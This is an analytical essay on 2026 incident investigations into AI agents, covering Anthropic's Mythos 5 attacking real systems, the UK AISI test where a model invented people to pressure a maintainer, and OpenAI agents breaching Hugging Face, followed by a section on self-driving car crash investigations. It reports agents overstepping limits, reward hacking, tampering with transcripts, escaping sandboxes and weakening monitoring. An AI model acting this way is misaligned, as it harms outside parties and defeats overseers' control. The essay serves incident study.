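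Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, so a misleading prompt should not have determined for long whether it thought the internet was real. However, the outputs of those actions were not independent evidence, because someone who built an elaborate fake internet would have faked many details at once.

The change in the model's answers during the run is better evidence of bias. Investigators asked at different points whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model decided to publish the malicious software, then fell close to zero by the time it published it. Evidence that the internet was real accumulated over that period, so a careful reasoner should have acknowledged the possibility more often.

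Resampling also showed that changing what the model wrote did not necessarily change its actions. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, extra evidence that the system was real raised the share of samples that mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time. When an output showed unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original approach, although in 22% of samples it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

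A reminder about the limits of the task had a strong but short-lived effect. The investigators inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope, and varied the number of turns between the message and the next action.

| Turns since the reminder | Share of replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. The effect is a causal regularity in the weak sense, since the investigators changed only the timing and the behaviour changed with it. It also weakens a suggestion from July that Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope, because Claude might stop following a single instruction given at the start of a run of nearly 1,900 actions. However,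 stopping a model that has already chosen a course is probably harder than keeping it from choosing that course.

The interpretability tools added little to the investigation. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 actions, but at 44 of these (19%) the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it was real. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic considers the result inconclusive by itself, so its revised diagnosis depends mainly on behavioural experiments, which do not require understanding the network's circuits.

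Opus 4.7 had a different fault from Mythos 5. In follow-up questioning, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to enter the company's system. When investigators asked who had given permission, it always replied that nobody had. Evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which it touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and a more forceful message from the user reduced that share to zero.

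The research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, was unusual. When investigators replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would be more likely than not to stop within 130 actions, but if its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

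When its instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty, the same model always did so within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but the command did not work. A working exit command would probably have prevented some of the harm without any new theory of neural networks, but it might not have helped with Mythos 5, which still had a target to attack.

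### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training data and found no definitive root cause of the biased reasoning, but it did find milder examples. A classifier flagged them in about 2–4% of training episodes for recent models. In the most common form, a model noticed that it was breaking a rule but decided that the tests would not check for it.

A rarer pattern looked more like the Mythos 5 incident. In about 0.025% of that model's training episodes, it justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the website or application was only a simulation, which was true in these cases. Many of the tasks had faults that made the intended solution impossible, and the model tried things like guessing passwords or inventing data. Anthropic suggests that because so much training takes place in simulations, models may learn to assume they are in one whenever they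 are uncertain.

This mechanism is plausible, but how often a model shows the habit in training does not predict its later behaviour very well. Late in training, Opus 5 justified bad behaviour this way in about 0.21% of certain computer tasks, compared with 0.14% for Mythos 5. Yet Opus 5 behaved much better in simulations of the incidents.

Anthropic also suspects that its training tasks had rewarded cheating. In April 2026, before the incidents came to light, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as exploitable scoring or broken tasks. It later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat. That version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the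 eight ordinary models, including Mythos 5, attacked at all. This supports cheating as a possible cause of such attacks, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than other Claude models in the kind of incident it was involved in.

A better lead is Anthropic's decision about which version of Mythos 5 to release. The company trained one version with a few early *alignment environments*, which are training tasks that reward a model for respecting limits. One kind gives the model a task that is impossible for a legitimate reason and rewards it only if it accepts failure. Anthropic trained another version without these environments and with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions.

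The version trained without the environments did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable. The company also had weak evidence that the environments made a model lazier and little evidence that they helped, so it released the version without them. It now thinks this was a mistake and that leaving them out probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

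Anthropic later tested the effect by resuming Mythos 5's reinforcement learning from a checkpoint halfway through, with a larger and more varied set of alignment environments. It then tested the resulting model in 12 simulated scenarios and scored its biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The average was about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the model with more alignment training.

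This is useful evidence that the training reduces the fault. It does not show what would have happened if Anthropic had released the other version, which had fewer and earlier environments. The original choice also involved a second change, the penalty for unnecessary questions. A model that learns to ask fewer questions might be less likely to check whether it has permission, although Anthropic does not report testing this.

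The decision was partly a process failure, since Anthropic saw a small warning and preferred the more usable model. But the company was also unsure what effect the environments would have, and no theory could predict it, so training both versions and comparing them was sensible. The comparison failed because the tests did not include the kind of situation in which Mythos 5 later went wrong.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

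Five days after Anthropic's first report, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed its own incident, which a wrongly connected test environment does not easily explain. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models on two simulated networks. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. On 28 July, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

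In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public offers of help for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. The institute found no resulting harm.

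The institute listed four contributing factors.

- The agent was persistent and kept looking for other routes when one failed.
- The task was hard, and a faulty prompt in some runs made it appear to have no legitimate solution. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.
- The agents had open internet access, and nobody had built monitoring to watch the tests as they ran. The institute had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough.
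- Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet to attack outsiders. It had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

The institute could have changed the internet access, monitoring and instructions with existing knowledge. Its explanation for the missing instructions also shows that it mistakenly believed alignment training would keep a model within limits that any human tester would take for granted. That resembles one of Downer's epistemic accidents. The institute says it did not anticipate behaviour of this kind and severity.

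The incident is also a rough check on Anthropic's July diagnosis. If Claude had attacked real systems mainly because a prompt wrongly said it was offline, it should have behaved better when evaluators deliberately gave it internet access. But Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because the exercise was different and the model could still have mistaken real people for characters in it.

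Five of the seven models took no such action, but they had only 44 runs between them, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved in a fifth of its runs, as Mythos 5 did, would have about a 13% chance of completing nine runs without an incident (0.8 to the power 9). The results therefore suggest that Mythos 5 is unusual, but they don't rule out a similar rate of misbehaviour in any one of the other five.

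### The October follow-ups

The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of this incident on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer because it mistook a real person for part of the exercise. During long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the record of the agent's work with a summary. The researchers added to this summary as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer.

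With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. So Mythos 5 mistaking the maintainer for a simulated character can't fully explain the attacks, at least in these replays.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm. The six were four Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all of them Claude, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

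Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may affect a model's answers to direct questions more than its behaviour during long, difficult tasks. If this is right, developers who test alignment mainly by asking questions will miss misaligned behaviour in such tasks. They did not test the idea, and doing so would require details of the training that only the developer has.

They also looked at the models' arguments. Mythos 5, for example, often concluded that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary carelessness would probably have produced some mistakes in the other direction. Every model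 they tested made such arguments, Mythos 5 most often.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model in the experiment that did not show the gap. The researchers think this may be partly because it was more likely to suspect that its alignment was being tested, a suspicion that generally led models not to attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says the institute and Anthropic disagree on this point, with better training as the rival explanation. Both explanations could be true. To the extent that suspicion explains the good results, the newer models may behave worse in real use than in tests.

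The models' suspicion that they were in a simulation also made Anthropic's own findings harder to interpret. In its September simulations, the newer models carried out seriously harmful actions only when they said, correctly, that the environment was fake. The institute still recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence, because models can also mistake a real environment for a fake one.

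Written reasoning can mislead monitoring software too. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the first incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic could improve the monitor this way without knowing why the model reasoned as it did. In the research-model incident, however, the same monitor caught anything only when the written reasoning was included.

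Most of the evidence about Anthropic's four incidents still comes from Anthropic. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript from its own tests and signed an agreement giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings from that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a much more limited METR review of an internal Anthropic document from August, and it cannot be used to confirm or correct the account of the incidents.

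Anthropic's revised diagnosis is more credible than its first, partly because it is less flattering. The UK institute also reached a similar conclusion about biased reasoning from a separate incident, but the two groups shared and discussed their findings, so their agreement is not fully independent.

### Random tests and targeted tests

Anthropic's first search also gives an idea of how hard it would have been to discover this behaviour by running more tests of the same kind. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rule of three, which gives an upper bound on a failure rate after a clean record, can also be turned round. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that happens with probability *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* independent runs:

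*n* ≈ 3 × 23,500 ≈ 70,000.

A company that ran 10,000 tests before a release would have about a 35% chance of seeing even one such event.

This calculation is only a rough guide. The runs involved different models and exercises, and the first search missed at least one incident. The six runs were not independent, because four of them were repeats of one exercise and involved attacks on the same company. If those four count as one event, the rate is three in 141,006 and the required number of runs doubles to about 141,000. Most of the runs may have had no open internet connection for a model to find, in which case they are weak evidence of what a model would do with one.

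After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs. At that rate, there would be a 97% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in two runs (1 − 0.18² ≈ 0.97).

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. For a single model,

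overall rate = share of runs with the dangerous conditions × rate of harmful action under those conditions.

A model can nearly always misbehave under a particular combination of conditions and still have a tiny overall rate of misbehaviour if that combination is rare. The targeted test starts with those conditions already in place.

The 82% figure also has serious weaknesses. Another model ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate is probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. In every harmful run, Mythos 5 correctly treated either the whole environment or the people and bots in it as fake. Nobody knows how often impossible tasks with unclear limits arise in real use. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs in the UK institute's exercise, which used the real internet and didn't try to provoke bad behaviour. This rate may be a better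 guide to how the model behaves in difficult security exercises, but it comes from only 43 runs and doesn't measure behaviour in ordinary use.

The comparison with other Claude models is probably more reliable than the 82% figure. In the same simulation, Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. But the order depends on the test. In simulations of attempts to leave a closed test environment, the older Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate at 70%, compared with 59% for Mythos 5.

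A missing test therefore explains much of Anthropic's surprise. The company says it had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. But it designed the successful test after learning exactly what had gone wrong, so the hindsight problem applies here as it does to any skipped test. Before the incidents, Anthropic could have tested thousands of other combinations, and no theory identified this one as especially dangerous.

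Anthropic did have some warnings. Its earlier reports had described Claude Fable 5 rationalising a price-fixing scheme in a business test, and Claude Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials. It also knew from training that impossible tasks encourage cheating. A competent team could have combined these observations into a test of what a model does when a security exercise has no legitimate solution. But the UK institute, whose job is to find such risks, was also surprised, which suggests the severity was hard to foresee.

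These incidents involved both kinds of failure. Anthropic and Irregular could have prevented the four intrusions by sealing the network, and the UK institute could have restricted its agents' internet access. Neither step required a better understanding of neural networks. But sealing the network would not have removed the tendency behind the intrusions, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious that tendency was. Nobody has fully explained why it was so strong in Mythos 5, and nobody could have predicted its strength from the model's training.

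Evaluators can now at least test for this kind of behaviour. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises before OpenAI released it. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI was able to warn OpenAI before the release without a theory of why the model did this.

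## Investigations of OpenAI's agents in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other organisations. In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a flag. The agents had no permission to contact each other or use the open internet, but they did both through a service that supplied them with software. The intrusion prompted Anthropic to search its own test runs.

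METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

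### Four patterns of behaviour

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' conduct to reward hacking, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation and adopting other agents' goals. To find out where these behaviours came from, OpenAI used automated monitors to review the reasoning and actions in millions of past training and test runs.

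The monitors found many cases in which training rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software package without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI's technical report describes another agent that had to put a particular time stamp on a post on a simulated social network, although the site had no function for this. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time directly, and training rewarded that too.

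This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, as one would expect if the rewards were reinforcing it. But a model may also find more ways to cheat simply because it is becoming more capable, so the rise doesn't show that the rewards caused it. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed.

The evidence on persistence is more striking. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved:

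(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Time may explain part of this, since an agent stuck on its task has longer to find the message board than one that solves its task and finishes. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part when allowed to reason for longer. Removing the broken tasks would probably have removed much of the pressure to cheat, whether the impossibility or the extra time mattered more.

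The agents also persisted because of a mistake. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted it. But some agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR concludes that most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. According to early reports, they had been trying to steal the answers. An agent seeking only the answer could have stopped once it had one, so METR's finding suggests that the agents were reasoning about how to satisfy a grader, much like the reward-seeking models in laboratory experiments.

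OpenAI's explanation of the unauthorised communication is less well supported. OpenAI trains models to divide work among several agents, which share information through a collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without this tool found other ways to communicate. Typically, one agent left a note for itself, and another found it and inferred that it could contact other agents. During one contributing training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

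OpenAI believes that this behaviour generalised from its multi-agent training, but it has not published the obvious test, a comparison with a model that had no such training. Alternatively, the model may have learned directly that a message board helped it earn rewards. According to Willison's timeline of the company's Black Hat talk, agents in earlier training runs had started such a board in May, and their messages were still there when OpenAI began training the persistent model on 11 June.

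Agents also took on goals from each other. One agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and looked for passwords or access that might help the group.

METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Others refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so most of this variation must have come from their tasks, the messages they had read or chance, rather than from differences in training.

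### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's staff had seen some of this behaviour well before July.

| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July response |
| 27 June | ExploitGym agents using the software service as a message board and a route into the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
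| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the service, which had crashed under their activity | OpenAI fixed the known flaws, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |

Rebuilding the service erased the agents' messages but did not change what the model had learned in training. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board using a different method.

In *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls the failure to pass on these warnings the biggest and most alarming of OpenAI's failures. He also points out that the company's blog post says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while its technical report says they "could have".

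These warnings are strong evidence of a process failure because they came before the intrusion and concerned the behaviour itself. Staff had already seen a message board, so they did not need to imagine a test that might have revealed one. OpenAI also had reason to expect trouble from the tasks. ExploitGym's creators had said that some might be impossible, and OpenAI's own results included 198 that no model had solved.

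Existing safeguards might have stopped the attack too. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It says that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

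In a separate experiment after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the system prompt and surrounding software that it uses in its products. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. These preliminary results suggest that a known measure can greatly reduce the behaviour even if nobody understands the network.

OpenAI had deliberately left out some protections to measure what the models could do without them. It relied on isolation instead, but the agents got around this by finding unknown flaws in the software service. People lacked knowledge of ordinary software rather than neural networks, as they did with the compiler fault that affected Claude in 2025.

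The scale of the agents' cooperation surprised outside experts. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that she had initially assumed that a few agents escaped separately, or that one agent had created several helpers. She also thought that reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled descriptions of something ordinary. Her surprise suggests that specialists could not easily have predicted the scale from public knowledge. OpenAI had better information, because its staff had already watched agents use a message board.

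### METR and Redwood Research's investigation

OpenAI invited METR and another independent organisation, Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They worked from the messages on the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They accepted no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says this did not affect anything important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

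To check how complete their records were, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, which makes METR's account of what happened on the board fairly reliable.

METR's account of why the incident happened is less certain. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the kind of replay that had changed Anthropic's diagnosis of its own incidents. METR had to rely much more on the agents' written reasons, which had been a poor guide to Mythos 5's actions.

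The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled the investigators.

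Agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, which made investigation harder. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the collection, contained false records of the commands that an agent had run. The false records that METR found were small, obvious tests of the method, intended to fool the automated grader. More skilful tampering would have been harder to detect.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never used the board. METR's main collection of transcripts covered only the agents that did, so it could not show how they differed from the rest. Comparing them with agents that had the same tasks but never used the board would have helped to separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of reading other agents' messages.

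OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

METR confirms that agents given impossible tasks cooperated to cheat, but the evidence about how this behaviour arose in training comes only from OpenAI. A model could have acquired the tendency from the collaboration tool, from rewards for using the earlier message board, or from both. Its July transcripts might look the same in each case, so more of them would be unlikely to settle the question.

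### Looking for the cause in training

In July, METR had proposed more thorough inquiries. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes. METR thinks independent researchers should lead such inquiries, or at least review them in depth, and acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months.

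The access it received in August fell well short of its list.

| What METR says a full inquiry needs | What METR had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts or the original environments | About 1,300 transcripts, mostly with small parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
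| Automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ideally, ablation of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

Ablation here means retraining a model without part of its data, which is much slower than ablating a prompt, as xAI did with Grok. Investigators would also need to train each version several times, because results vary with the random seed.

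For the Hugging Face incident, one version could leave out the tasks that rewarded cheating and another could leave out the multi-agent training. Suppose that agents attack in 8% of runs if their training included both, and in none if either was missing. Removing either one would then prevent every attack, so it would make no sense to ask what share of the attacks each had caused. The company could remove whichever was easier to do without.

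Anthropic has run a similar experiment on one of its own models. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi and colleagues put a model they had deliberately trained to cheat into a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The model attacked the service that supplied its software, spread through the simulated network, and tried to get the answer key from Hugging Face and take over the grader. In another simulation, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. The model went ahead with the attack after confirming that the site appeared to be real. An earlier version, from before the model was rewarded for cheating, never made an unauthorised attack.

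The two versions differed in this extra training, so the experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to this sort of attack. OpenAI's monitors had no comparison model and had found only that cheating rose during training. But the simulation may have left out conditions that mattered in July, and the experiment cannot show how much of the OpenAI model's behaviour came from rewarded cheating.

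### The long-running model

OpenAI had already had trouble in 2026 with another persistent model, which could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model.

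In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the task instructions said to submit them to a public website. The model followed the task instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so. Earlier models had given up at that restriction. The conflicting instructions explain why the model tried to publish the results, but not why it worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

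OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. According to OpenAI, improving the model's results on the new tests also made it behave more safely in real use. This is a modest success in predicting the model's behaviour, even though nobody had explained that behaviour at the level of circuits.

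Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but objected that the remedies mostly treated symptoms. OpenAI reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions when it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. Mowshowitz would have preferred a model that rarely attempted them.

The post appeared on 20 July, the day that OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. By then OpenAI had paused the model, built new safeguards and restored access, so it had probably known for some time that a persistent model might try to escape its test environment. This makes the decision to resume ExploitGym on 7 July harder to excuse.

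### Is OpenAI's explanation too prosaic?

OpenAI's technical report describes the Hugging Face incident as an outlier that resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The events were impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other models away from their goals. Mowshowitz argues that these were not a coincidence, since developers will always include some impossible tasks by mistake, and they train models to persist because persistence is useful. Stuck agents that will not give up then have a reason to look for help. He considers reinforcement learning the root cause and doubts that removing individual opportunities to cheat will stop models from looking for others.

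Whether the causes were linked makes a large difference to how often such incidents should occur. Suppose that each of the three conditions is present in one test in ten. If they are independent, all three coincide in one test in 1,000. But if an impossible task leads to prolonged effort half the time, and prolonged effort leads to contact with other agents half the time, the combination occurs in

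1/10 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/40

of tests, which is 25 times as often.

The evidence favours Mowshowitz on this point. Agents with unsolved tasks dominated the message board, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to join it. Much the same thing had happened in May, when an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. The combination produced a message board twice in about two months, so it was not very rare under OpenAI's conditions.

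Several facts nevertheless support OpenAI's more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's usual system prompt and software had a large effect on the models' behaviour, which suggests that it depended heavily on the situation. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part. When agents tampered with transcripts, they were mostly trying to fool an automated grader, and Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the independent investigation reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

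*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* argues that a bad action does not by itself show that a model is misaligned, and that researchers who have investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. However, Anthropic's investigation of Claude made the models' conduct look worse than it had at first.

Cotra disagrees with a reassuring account mostly about how severe the incident was. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known reward hack involved one agent that altered a test or read a file of answers. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked for days on ways to undermine the grader and hide their tracks, and some sacrificed their own tasks to help the others. Cotra writes that the incident felt more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover. This is a personal judgement that nobody can measure. Even if she is right about the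 danger, the explanation might simply be that cheating had been rewarded.

OpenAI and its critics agree on some points. OpenAI acknowledges that its training reinforced cheating, and Mowshowitz thinks much of its plan is good, including penalising misaligned behaviour during training. They disagree about whether such measures will remove the underlying tendency or only the forms of it that OpenAI has found. Tests in situations unlike the Hugging Face incident could help settle this. The UK institute's results for GPT-6 Astra were not encouraging, but it is unclear how much of the new training that model had received. In October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI described two more cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring and said it had no satisfying explanation.

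## Accident boards, recalls and incident databases

Most of the evidence about faults in chatbots and agents comes from their developers, who choose what to publish. With automated cars, by contrast, US agencies can demand records after a crash and publish findings the company dislikes. The agencies' investigations also test an old prediction about neural networks.

### The warning of 2016

In 2016, a Tesla Model S using the company's Autopilot system hit a truck in a fatal crash in Florida. MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* then warned that investigators might be unable to explain such accidents. Carmakers were increasingly training networks to recognise objects on the road, and when a network misidentifies one, it may be "hard (though not impossible)" to find out which feature of the image caused the error. Karl Iagnemma, the founder of a self-driving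 taxi company, said that an "end-to-end" system, in which a single network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking, would be difficult to interrogate.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, later concluded that the probable cause of the Florida crash included the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation. This finding explains why the driver didn't take over from the software, but not why the software missed the truck. The board's report on a 2018 crash in Arizona examines the software in much more detail.

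### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's records.

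| Seconds before impact | How the software labelled the woman | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
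| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough for the car to stop, but the software kept changing its label for her and never labelled her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its label and earlier positions. The changing labels did so much harm because Uber's engineers had designed the software to discard those positions and treat the object as new whenever its label changed, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes, but it made no allowance for a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crossing.

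The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software delayed braking for one second, in case it was a false alarm or the supervisor took over. It did not alert the supervisor to this delay. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

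A rough calculation shows how much the limit mattered. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops within a distance of

*d* = *v*² / 2*a*.

The car was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second (43 mph) and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. At Uber's braking limit, it needed about 27 metres to stop. The police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at much less than the actual 39 mph.

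Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 slightly different versions of the woman's walk across the road. With its emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a closed track with a dummy.

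The supervisor was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of the drive looking down, and looked up about one second before the impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time. Decades of research have found that people are poor at monitoring automation and miss more of its failures when failures are rare. Uber nevertheless reduced the crew from two people to one about five months before the crash. It rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at its supervisors, even though it had already caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule.

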